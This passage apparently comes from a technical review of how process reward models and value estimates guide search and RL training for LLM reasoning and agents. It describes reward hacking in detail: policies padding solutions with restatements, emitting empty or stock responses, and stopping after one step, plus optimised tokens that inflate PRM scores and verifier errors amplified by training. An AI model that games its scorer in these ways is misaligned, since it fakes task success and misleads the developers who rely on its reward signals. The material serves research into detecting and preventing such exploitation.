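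Yu and colleagues instead found the largest losses on hard problems. The results seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of one final answer. On easy problems the policy is usually right already, so a search has little to gain and can lose a lot of accuracy by selecting odd solutions. Yu and colleagues measured coverage, which is close to 100% on easy problems with or without search. On hard problems each extra independent attempt can raise coverage, and a search that repeats itself loses many of those attempts.

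Falling accuracy on easy problems is better evidence of exploitation than falling coverage, because losing diversity does not by itself make the average solution worse. The examples of repetitive and very short text also suggest exploitation. But Snell and colleagues did not sample continuations from the chosen prefixes, so we don't know at which step the scores diverged from the true values.

Their evidence from *lookahead search* is weaker. This method writes up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. That should make the scores more accurate, but the method generally did worst. One explanation they give is that the most powerful search exploits the PRM most. The other is that looking ahead uses up the budget. With three extra steps, each candidate counts as four samples, so the method can consider only a quarter as many candidates.

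They also found that a PRM trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues was easy to exploit, even with best-of-N. They suspect the cause was a change of policy, since GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions and PaLM 2 wrote the ones under test.

### Tree search across 23 problem sets

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared nine guided search variants with best-of-N. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, and the scorer was the Qwen PRM from the calibration tests. The table shows average accuracy and the total text generated:

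| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best of 8, by score of last step | 72.7% | 82 |
| Keep the best of 6 next steps | 71.6% | 56 |
| Keep the best of 20 next steps | 71.2% | 187 |
| Beam search with 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 |

Coverage for the eight independent solutions was 79.8%, so a better scorer could have gained about seven points.

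Raising the number of candidate steps from 6 to 20 tripled the amount of text generated and left accuracy almost unchanged. If the larger search were finding more spuriously high scores, accuracy should have dropped clearly. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until a higher PRM score seems unlikely to justify more sampling. A version that sampled more at the start scored 71.4%, compared with 70.5% for the basic version. Overall, the PRM scores seem more likely to carry little information about the next step than to lead the search towards bad steps.

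#### Do the scores work as values?

Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM approximates values poorly. They define a prefix's value as 1 if at least one continuation reaches a correct answer with valid reasoning, and 0 otherwise. This differs from the policy's chance of success, because a prefix from which the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts would have a value of 1.

They found that the correlation between the PRM's scores and whether the solution turned out to be correct was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. They took the decline as a sign that the PRM becomes less reliable further from the answer, but even perfect values would correlate less with the outcome at earlier steps, because the outcome still depends on steps that the policy has not yet written. For example, if half of the prefixes have a value of 0.8 and the other half 0.2,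 exact values have a correlation of only 0.6 with the outcome. The 0.5 near the end is stronger evidence against the PRM, because the outcome is nearly settled by then and a perfect value model would have a correlation close to 1.

The correlation was also higher on GSM8K and MATH, the PRM's training domains, than on the other 21 sets until about 30 steps before the end. This gap is consistent with poor generalisation to unfamiliar problems. But some of the other sets are so easy or so hard that nearly all solutions have the same outcome, which alone can make a correlation low. Best-of-eight accuracy, for example, was 98.4% on one set of word problems and 13.3% on the 2025 AIME.

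#### Tree search that scores only finished solutions

The Monte Carlo tree search in this study completed every new prefix and used only the PRM's score for the finished solution. Its average was low because of one set of science and technology questions, where it scored 31.7% and best-of-eight scored 74.0%. Without that set, the search averaged 73.0% and best-of-eight averaged 72.6%. This supports the finding that finished solutions are easier to score, but the search used eleven times as much text as best-of-eight to gain that small lead.

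The company DeepSeek described a more ambitious attempt in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model. It broke answers into parts and ran Monte Carlo tree search guided by a pretrained value model. It then trained both the policy and the value model on the solutions found and repeated the process, as AlphaGo's developers had done for Go. DeepSeek reported that search with a pretrained value model can improve answers, but that repeating the cycle did not keep improving the model.

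The report gives two reasons for the failure. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game allows moves, so the developers capped the number of extensions from each prefix, which could leave the search stuck among mediocre options. Every step of the search also depended on the value model, and it was hard to train one accurate enough to judge small steps. The report gives no figures and no comparison to show how much each problem contributed, and it warns that the failure does not prove the approach unworkable.

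Search also has less to gain when the reasoning model is strong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt and 86.7% with a majority vote, and at least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0% of them. A perfect scorer choosing among those attempts would have solved about one more problem in 30 than the vote did.

### A scorer that rewards fluent text

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained PRM, Math-Shepherd, with a much cruder score, the policy's own *perplexity*, which is low when the model assigns the text high probability. The experiments ran beam search with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the search scored k² candidates each round and kept k.

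With the PRM, going from width 1 to width 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral. With perplexity as the scorer, the same search left Qwen's accuracy flat and lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. The PRM result is encouraging because the PRM was trained on mathematics and many of the questions were on other subjects. However, width 1 means a single unselected sample, so part of the gain may come from generating much more text. The study has no best-of-N or majority-vote baseline.

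Dalal and colleagues derive a maximum useful number of candidates,

n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the typical score error. If Δ is 2.33 times σ, the limit is about 16 candidates. The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is correct however many the policy writes, so a wider search adds only wrong ones. Dalal and colleagues describe this as the worst case. When good candidates keep appearing at a steady rate, ordinary noise produces no such limit, as the theory section explained.

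The losses with perplexity probably have a different cause. Fluent but mistaken steps can be more predictable than careful ones, and a wider search finds more of them. This would be a systematic error in the scorer rather than random noise.

In one biology test with Mistral, Dalal and colleagues examined 25 questions that the single sample got right and the width-4 search got wrong. The search's wrong solutions consistently had better scores than the single sample's correct ones, a pattern they call *reward inversion*. But a search that maximises a score will usually end with a better score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right. The comparison would be more informative if it included the questions on which the search corrected a mistake.

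*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking, or scoring well without properly doing the task, in more capable systems, coding agents that search over versions of a program. More search did not remove the problem in typical cases, and the most severe cases often became worse. One would expect this pattern from rare, large errors in a score, although the scores here do not come from a value model that judges reasoning prefixes.

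### A case where value guidance works

In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained gains at budgets of up to 256 solutions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions to about 45,000 problems. Models of four sizes wrote the beginnings of these solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 completed them. The value model learned to predict whether a completion would be correct, incorrect or cut off by the length limit.

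Their test set was the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of HMMT, another American school competition. The table shows average accuracy when the small DeepSeek model generated the solutions, with a budget of 256. In both columns the final answer comes from a vote weighted by the scores:

| Scorer | Weighted vote without search | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| New value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
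| Reward model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen PRM | 39.8% | 40.2% |

A plain majority vote scored 39.7%. The new value model therefore added 6.0 points in total, 3.5 from weighting the votes and 2.5 from guiding the search. Both methods generate about the same amount of text, so this comparison is fairer than one that matches only the number of finished solutions.

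Wang and colleagues also ran a control that most other studies lack, in which the same search chose among partial solutions at random but kept the weighted vote at the end. The value-guided search did better at every budget. A mixture, in which about half of the search trees chose at random, performed roughly in between. The scores for unfinished solutions must therefore have carried useful information.

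#### Why this search did not break down

Wang and colleagues' search made only light use of the value model's scores. It chose among blocks of 4,096 tokens and kept half of the candidates each time. The small model's solutions averaged about 12,800 tokens, so a typical solution went through only about three selections. The search that Yu and colleagues tested was more selective, keeping one candidate in eight after every reasoning step. When Wang and colleagues tried block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens, accuracy fell as the blocks shrank below 4,096. With 16-token blocks, a typical solution would go through about 800 selections, and a wrong score could mislead the search at any of them.

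The method also guards against a single overrated solution by running several independent searches, which keeps the solutions varied, and then taking a vote. When Wang and colleagues instead returned the highest-scoring solution, search no longer had an advantage.

Some of the gain may come from avoiding cut-offs rather than from better mathematical judgement. Up to half of the small model's ordinary responses hit the length limit, and the value model had learned to predict this. Guided solutions were about 12% shorter on average. Comparing only finished solutions would show how much of the gain came from avoiding cut-offs.

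#### Unfamiliar text and stronger generators

The two older PRMs test how well search works on unfamiliar text, because they were trained on short solutions and nothing like the DeepSeek model's long reasoning. Guiding the search with either of them added only 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to unfamiliarity. If they are right, unfamiliarity made the scores nearly useless for choosing blocks but did not make results worse than they were without search. However, the search made so few selections per solution that the experiment would probably miss errors that appear only under strong selection.

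The new value model was trained to predict the success of one generator, but it also guided larger ones. Search beat an unweighted majority vote by 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but by only 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. On the 2025 AIME, the larger model scored 59.6% with search and 67.0% with the vote. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may have been too unlike the value model's training data. The larger model also had a budget of 64 solutions instead of 128, which may have limited how much search could help. Because the vote was unweighted, these results don't separate the effect of search from the effect of weighting.

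### Measuring exploitation directly

A direct test would track which prefixes a search chooses as it considers more candidates. For each problem, the value model picks the best of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 prefixes, and the policy then completes each winner many times. The average result of these completions is the winner's Monte Carlo value. The winner's score can only rise on average as the pool grows, so a rising score alone doesn't show that the search is finding better prefixes. If the Monte Carlo value rises too, the search is working despite some overestimation. If it stays level, the scores contain no useful information about the differences between candidates. If it falls while the score rises, until the winner is worse than a prefix chosen at random, the search is exploiting the value model's errors.

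This measurement does not depend on how varied the finished solutions are, because it concerns one prefix at a time. It also needs few samples per problem. With 64 completions of each winner on 500 problems, sampling error in the average value would be about 0.003 at most. Repeating the measurement with the same generator and two value models, only one of them trained on that type of problem, would test the effect of unfamiliarity.

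None of these studies reports both quantities as the budget grows. Dalal and colleagues compare scores with final answers, but only for 25 selected failures and with perplexity as the score. Snell and colleagues show that accuracy falls as search expands on easy problems, but they do not report the values of the chosen prefixes. Yu and colleagues came closest. In the MATH searches they examined for selection failures, they sampled 16 continuations from each of 64 candidates (1,024 per round), but they reported only whether any continuation succeeded. Comparing the success rates of the chosen and discarded prefixes in the same data would show whether the OVM chose worse prefixes than random selection would.

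## Training experiments: process scores used as the reward

A search uses a PRM's score to choose a prefix, then discards the score. When developers use the score as a training reward, an error in it does more lasting damage because it changes the policy. The error doesn't cancel on average, as an error in a critic's baseline does, because the reward defines what training maximises. If a PRM overrates one particular step by 0.5, the average update favours that step too strongly.

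If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, an overestimate that is the same for every response cancels out, unless the responses earn different numbers of step rewards.

### Adding up step scores

Reinforcement learning normally adds up all the rewards in an episode. In the algebra problem from the first section, suppose a PRM gives each correct step 0.95 and a correct final answer adds 1. A four-step solution then earns 4 × 0.95 + 1 = 4.8. A response that states x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, restates it nine times and never gives an answer earns 10 × 0.95 = 9.5.

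Every score in this example could be right, because a restatement is a correct step that leaves the chance of solving the problem unchanged. The mistake is to add that chance to the reward again at every step. If each step's reward were only the change in score, a restatement would add nothing. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) similarly describes the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues as advantage-like signals.

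*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with PPO. The model solved 24.9% of MATH problems before training and 30.6% after training with a reward for final correctness alone. When the PRM's step scores were added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2% within one epoch. Standardising the scores only delayed the decline.

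In one case, the problem asked for the tenth term of a sequence. The trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96. Later steps were a single word or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The rewards added up to 146, whereas a correct answer earned 5 points under the study's settings. The PRM gave the meaningless steps low scores, but these were still positive and so added to the total. The high scores for the vague early steps may also have been reasonable as values, since a model could still solve the problem from there.

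Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero, giving min(r − η, 0), so an extra step can never raise the total. *Delta* rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. When these rewards are summed from any step onwards, the later scores cancel, leaving that step's score plus the reward for the final answer. Padding added later therefore can't increase an earlier step's return, but Delta can still favour an overrated step over a better one.

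With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%. Across six models, the repaired process reward changed MATH accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points compared with training on final correctness alone. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the PRM added little beyond the reward for correct answers.

### Replacing the sum with the minimum

Best-of-N systems often score a solution by its worst step. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to training. Its method, PURE, trains the policy to maximise the expected value of the lowest step score, min(r₁, …, rₙ). If step w has the lowest score, every step up to and including w gets a return of r_w, because the earlier steps led to it. Steps after w get zero, because they no longer affect the minimum.

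PURE gets this result from ordinary summing code by reweighting the scores first:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The temperature T controls how strongly the lowest score dominates. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.0003, 0.0007 and 0.0999. Their sum is 0.101, compared with 1.8 for the original scores. The weights add up to 1, so the sum can't exceed the highest original score, however many steps the response has.

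Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues and compared the two rules. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, below the 39.5% of the untrained model. In one of their examples, summing made three planning steps more likely and the faulty solution steps that followed less likely, which teaches a model to plan without solving. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests for the minimum rule:

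| Model | Before training | Final answers only | PRM only | PRM plus final answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

Training on PRM scores alone roughly matched training on final answers, and runs that used the PRM reached the same MATH500 accuracy in about 30% as many steps. The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because most of that model's lead comes from one test of 40 problems, where it scored 82.5% and the model trained on final answers scored 60%. Its average lead on the other four tests was 0.6 points. The figures also come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't reflect any later collapse.

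Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the incentive to add steps but creates one to stop early. If each step has a 5% chance of a low score, a ten-step solution avoids low scores 60% of the time and a one-step response 95% of the time. Without a reward for the final answer, nothing offsets the risk of continuing. The policy trained only on PRM scores broke down at training step 270. Policies that broke down this way wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues point out that a PRM scores each step from only the text so far, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows.

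They consider this failure inevitable when the PRM is the only source of reward, and recommend adding final answers for some problems. Training could still fail with these answers included. In a run with doubled process rewards, the answer checker began to accept long, repetitive responses, and accuracy collapsed within five updates.

### Which errors do harm

In mathematics, researchers can check a final answer but cannot measure exactly how good each step is. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which the quality of each step can be measured exactly. A program allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. A 4-billion-parameter model explains the decision by citing the features responsible.

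There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so a computer can find every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but no longer does if any feature is removed from the set. The true reward is an F1 score, which combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. If three features settle the decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55.

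Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the scorer in seven ways. They trained the model against each version for 150 steps and measured the true reward throughout. Before training, they also estimated each scorer's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The model's true reward started at 0.731, and where the table gives two results, they come from two runs:

| Scorer used in training | Selection error | True reward after training |
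|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated (one access rule missing) | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse (confuses related features) | 0.03 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | 0.09 | 0.865 |
| Random errors in 5% of features | 0.04 | 0.821 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors in 30% of features | 0.31 | 0.641 |
| Recall only | 0.13 | 0.692 |
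| Sufficiency (do the cited features settle the decision?) | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The sufficiency scorer gives full marks to the explanation with five irrelevant features because the cited features together determine the decision. The policy learned to exploit this. In the first run, the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On access rules it had not trained on, its sufficiency score reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

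Scorers that mostly preserved the ranking did little or no harm, even when their scores were inaccurate. At the start of training, the language-model judge gave an average of 0.884 to explanations worth 0.731. The explanations in a group shared this overestimate, so it largely cancelled out. The decision-only scorer, by contrast, gave full marks to nearly every response because nearly all of them stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal.

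Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that scorers that overestimate do 2.3 times as much damage as scorers that underestimate, for the same amount of ranking error. Random errors in 15% or 30% of features were also harmful, leaving the policy about as badly off as the sufficiency scorer did. These errors were easier to notice, though, because the noisy scorers' scores ended at about 0.5 or lower, while the sufficiency scorer's scores were close to 1 during training.

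The size of the effect is uncertain. In all ten runs on a second implementation, training on sufficiency ended below training on the exact reward, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the shortfall was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. The task also scores the reasons cited in a short explanation rather than the successive steps of a solution.

### When policy updates amplify accepted errors

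A fixed scorer's errors need not become more common during training. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for when they do. Their verifier accepts or rejects complete responses. It accepts every correct response (G) and some incorrect ones (H), and rejects the rest (N). Let q be the share of accepted responses that are incorrect, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of each group's log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters. Under idealised, noise-free training, q grows exactly when

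(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because common errors make up more of the rewarded samples.

In the simplest case, a separate adjustable parameter sets each group's probability. The first term is then −1 and the second is 2q, so accepted errors grow as a share only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. A neural network uses the same parameters for all three groups, so the first term can be positive and accepted errors can grow from a smaller starting share. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness fell throughout when q started at 0.5, rose and then fell when it started at 0.3, and kept rising when it started at 0.1.

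They also tested a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on a task that required replacing every digit in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that had those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct responses, wrong responses that the verifier accepted, and responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the initial training had already taught the model the shortcut, the result shows how far training can amplify an error but not how often a policy would discover one.

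Moya and colleagues prove that such errors cannot be detected from the training record alone, because the record would be identical if every accepted response were correct. Detecting them requires information from outside the verifier. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of responses were correct.

### New text or old errors

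The sufficiency scorer is a formula with no training data, so no input can be out of distribution for it. Its bias toward padding could be measured before training began, and the policy only had to produce padded explanations more often. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require the extrapolation errors seen in the Hopper experiments. The evidence from learned PRMs is mixed.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* repeated PURE's training with two PRMs built from the same language model and the same solutions. One learned from human labels, and the other from a language model's probabilities for where the first error lay. Policies trained with the human-labelled PRM came to write empty or almost empty responses, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. Its training solutions probably included nothing like these responses, so this is plausibly a case of a PRM scoring unfamiliar text too high.

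With the other PRM, the two mathematics-specialised policies finished training without collapsing, but the general 7-billion-parameter policy learned to write one correct opening step and stop. Given |2n − 7| = 3, for example, it split the equation into two cases and ended there, and the PRM gave it a score of 0.99. A correct first step is very familiar text for a PRM, and the score correctly reflected that the step was valid. As an estimate of value, however, it was too high, because this policy no longer went on to solve the problem.

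The paper also reports on a PRM trained by ordinary supervised learning on the second PRM's labels. The empty responses did not return, but the policy wrote entire solutions as a single step. The weakness a policy finds therefore seems to depend more on the labels than on the training method. Adding final answers for 10% of problems did not reliably delay reward hacking, and one model collapsed earlier. The remedy proposed by Cheng and colleagues is therefore less dependable than their own runs suggested.

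Tiwari and colleagues found a similar split when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on AIME problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With the Qwen PRM, the policy soon produced only a stock sentence announcing a step-by-step solution, which contains no wrong step for this PRM to penalise. Its reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and its accuracy fell to zero.

With a small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The low accuracy is weak evidence on its own, because AIME problems are so hard for this policy that there was little correct reasoning to reinforce. A more informative test used new problems, where the average score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.64 after it, but fell to 0.47 when GPT-4o rephrased the trained policy's solutions. About 43% of the gain therefore depended on wording.

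Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would inflate scores. Adding 100 optimised tokens to flawed solutions raised the small Skywork PRM's average score from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. This result is the closest match to the Hopper failure, because in both cases an optimiser found strange inputs with very high scores. The same attack raised the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's score only from 0.32 to 0.38 and lowered the Qwen PRM's score. The policies trained with these PRMs had found easier exploits in ordinary language.

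### Retraining the scorer

Developers can update a PRM on the policy's new responses so that it learns from the exploits that training uncovers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes PRIME, a method that updates the PRM continuously using only the correctness of final answers. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a method that works in rounds. Each round adds the current policy's behaviour to a set of negative examples, retrains the PRM on this set and on expert demonstrations, then trains the policy against the new PRM. A penalty keeps each policy close to the previous one, which limits how far it can move into text that the PRM has not yet been trained to score.

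There is little direct evidence of how much retraining the PRM improves reasoning. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five tests, and the model they trained only on final answers averaged 48.3% from the same starting point. The two models were trained with different recipes, and neither run used a frozen version of PRIME's PRM. A cleaner test would train the same policy once with a frozen PRM and once with an updated one, then compare both PRMs' scores with Monte Carlo values.

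The labels determine which errors retraining can fix. If they come from final answers, an empty response counts as a failure, so its score should fall. The score of a lone opening step should also fall if the new data include responses that stop there. If the labels record only whether steps are correct, the opening step keeps its high score. Retraining also can't prevent padding when the reward is the sum of the step scores, because the correct score for a restatement is still the same as for the step before it.

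*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), another survey, says that training the scorer and policy together reduces the mismatch that develops when the scorer is frozen, but that the two can develop a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. It also reports that scorers trained only on self-generated signals often fail to become reliable, so new responses need to come with new information about which of them are good.

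## Agents: value estimates over actions in web, device and robot tasks

A language-model agent clicks, types or moves a robot arm, and the environment determines what happens next. Because trying actions out is slow or risky, many agents learn action values from stored records by bootstrapping. Fujimoto and colleagues' simulated robots learned falsely high values under similar conditions.

### What an environment changes

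In written reasoning, an action creates exactly one prefix and has that prefix's value, but an action in an environment can lead to several states, so its value is an average over them. Suppose a click opens the right page 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck, and the policy succeeds from the right page 90% of the time. The click's value is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the stored data contain this click only once, its bootstrapped target is 0.90 if the page opened and 0 if it didn't. Value estimates for agents are therefore exposed to a source of extrapolation error that text generation avoids, which is poor estimates of random transitions.

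Monte Carlo correction is also harder for agents. VinePPO can restart a solution from any prefix, but an agent cannot undo sending a message or buying the wrong item. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, gives slow applications, interface fees and irreversible side effects as reasons to train on stored interactions instead.

Even a harmless action may not give the same result when repeated. In *Digi-Q*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate Android phones and found that one shopping site often blocked the agents, while another ignored the Enter key. Their emulator started every episode at the home screen, so to revisit a state halfway through a task, an agent would have to repeat its earlier actions, and the same screens might not appear.

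*GUI-Libra* (2026) points out that a small early mistake can lead an agent to states that the stored data cover poorly, where it has not learned how to recover. A demonstration also usually records only one action where several would have worked, so an unrecorded action isn't necessarily a bad one.

### Early systems: token values and turn values

Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced ILQL in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. The method learns a value for every possible next token from a fixed dataset, and they tested it on word games, dialogues and Reddit comments. They favored bootstrapping because it can combine good parts of different records. In their example, texts that begin "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the most positive texts also begin that way. A model of average outcomes avoids this opening, whereas a bootstrapped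 model can learn that the opening has an excellent continuation.

ILQL's target contains a soft maximum over only the recorded actions, so an action missing from the data can't inflate it. When the model fits a state's value to the values of the actions taken there, it weights errors by τ if its estimate is too low and by 1 − τ if it is too high. If the data contain equally many actions worth 0 and 1, the state's value is τ. Setting τ = 0.5 gives the average, and a τ near 1 gives almost the maximum.

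The problem of actions missing from the training data also arises when the model writes text. ILQL takes each token's probability from a model that imitates the data and multiplies it by exp(β(Q − V)), where Q − V is the token's estimated advantage. With β = 4, overrating that advantage by 2 multiplies the token's odds by about 3,000, enough to raise its probability from 0.0001 to 0.23. ILQL therefore adds a loss that lowers the values of tokens absent from the data. Snell and colleagues report that filtering out unlikely tokens often works as well.

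On a dialogue task that penalised questions with yes-or-no answers, ILQL scored −5.57. A method that learned only the value of the recorded behaviour scored −5.91, so bootstrapping added little. A token-level version of conservative Q-learning, which penalises unrecorded actions, scored −7.32 and was about four times as sensitive to its settings. These methods differ in several ways, so the scores don't isolate the effect of any one safeguard.

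*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) estimates values for whole turns of a conversation, so bootstrapped errors pass through fewer steps. Its worst-case error bound is smaller than the bound for token-level values by a factor of γ√L, where L is the maximum number of tokens per turn. For γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

ArCHer trains on all of the agent's past episodes. Its training target averages the values of turns that the current policy writes, rather than taking the maximum over possible turns. But the policy learns to write turns with high estimated values, so it can still favor turns that are overrated. ArCHer limits this problem by using the lower of two separately trained estimates and by collecting new episodes, which reveal when a turn was overrated. In the game Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that PPO needed more than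 100,000 to reach.

Without new episodes, Zhou and colleagues warn, optimising the values directly often leads to severe overestimation. They tested several ways of learning Twenty Questions from stored games alone. Each unsuccessful turn costs one point, so the worst possible score is −20:

| Training on stored games | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitate all games | −16.8 |
| Imitate the best games | −15.4 |
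| Soft maximum in the target, policy kept near the data | −14.1 |
| Value of recorded behaviour in the target, policy kept near the data | −14.5 |
| Soft maximum in the target, policy unrestrained | −20 |
| Same, with an added imitation loss | −15.3 |

The unrestrained agent never guessed the word, although imitating the same games would have done better. Removing the soft maximum from the target lowered the score by only 0.4 points, so keeping the policy near the data mattered far more. These scores fit the explanation that the policy moved towards overrated turns, but they don't prove it, because policy updates on stored data can become unstable for other reasons.

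### Phone control from stored episodes

Digi-Q learned from 1,000 to 1,300 stored episodes per task set, with Gemini 1.5 Pro judging success. Its training target for the values averages over actions the policy might take, without taking a maximum. Once the values are trained, Digi-Q samples 16 candidate actions at each recorded state from a model that imitates the data, and trains the policy to copy the highest-valued one if it looks better than average. Because Digi-Q takes the maximum only after training the values, errors in that choice cannot feed back into them. The candidates are also limited to actions that the original agent might plausibly have taken.

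On shopping tasks, Digi-Q succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the best earlier method for stored data and 25.0% for the agent that had collected the data. Success rose steadily as the number of candidate actions increased from 1 to 16, with no sign that errors in the value estimates did harm when the highest-valued action was chosen.

When Bai and colleagues replaced bootstrapped targets with the actual outcomes of the stored episodes, success fell to 37.5%. They attribute the drop to noise, since each recorded state has only one outcome. Bootstrapping can spread errors, but it worked better here, where repeated rollouts were unavailable.

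In a second ablation, Bai and colleagues kept the same value model but trained the policy by ordinary policy gradients. The policy moved more than twice as far from the recorded behaviour and succeeded 37.5% of the time, with large variation between runs. This doesn't test the safeguard, because the policy trained only on recorded actions and the value model never had to score an unfamiliar one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the instability came from making actions with negative advantages less likely.

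The clearest fault Bai and colleagues found was that values built on features from standard vision and language models varied too little with the action, so clicks on different parts of the screen could get similar values. PPO critics have the same fault. To address it, the researchers first trained the underlying model to predict whether an action would visibly change the screen. Without this step, success was 31.9%.

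Two other agent systems also use learned values. *VETTA* (2026) estimates values for both turns and tokens and had higher overall success than its competitors on four benchmarks. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) is more relevant to value errors because it tested how to handle episodes that reach their time limit before the task is finished. The standard method uses the critic's estimate for the value of the missing steps. Assuming a value of zero instead, which is usually too low but makes the error predictable, gave faster learning and higher final success.

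### Choosing actions on live websites

Agent Q, a web agent from 2024, used tree search, which requires a way to return to earlier pages. Bai and colleagues group it with methods that depend on fresh interaction and Monte Carlo values. *Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) avoids going back by scoring actions before the agent takes any of them. At each step, a vision-language model proposes three actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest learned value.

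The value model learned from 9,000 to 17,000 stored episodes per proposing model, gathered over several rounds that included deliberate exploration. Like ILQL, it uses a soft maximum over recorded actions, and a higher τ moves the target closer to the true maximum. When the data contained many failures, a high τ made the values overconfident and the results worse, so Biré and colleagues lowered it from 0.8 to 0.7. This is direct, if informal, evidence that moving the target closer to a maximum inflates an agent's values.

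They tested the agents on 590 tasks on live websites:

| Model proposing actions | Its own single choice | Random choice among three | Highest value among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

The values clearly helped, since choosing at random among the same number of proposals did much worse. Adding more candidates did not help. With the smallest model, success was 55.7% with three candidates, 53.9% with five and 54.5% with eight, each with an uncertainty of more than one point. These differences are too small to show that adding candidates lowered success. Biré and colleagues suggest that the extra actions were out-of-distribution for the value model, or were fillers such as refreshing the page.

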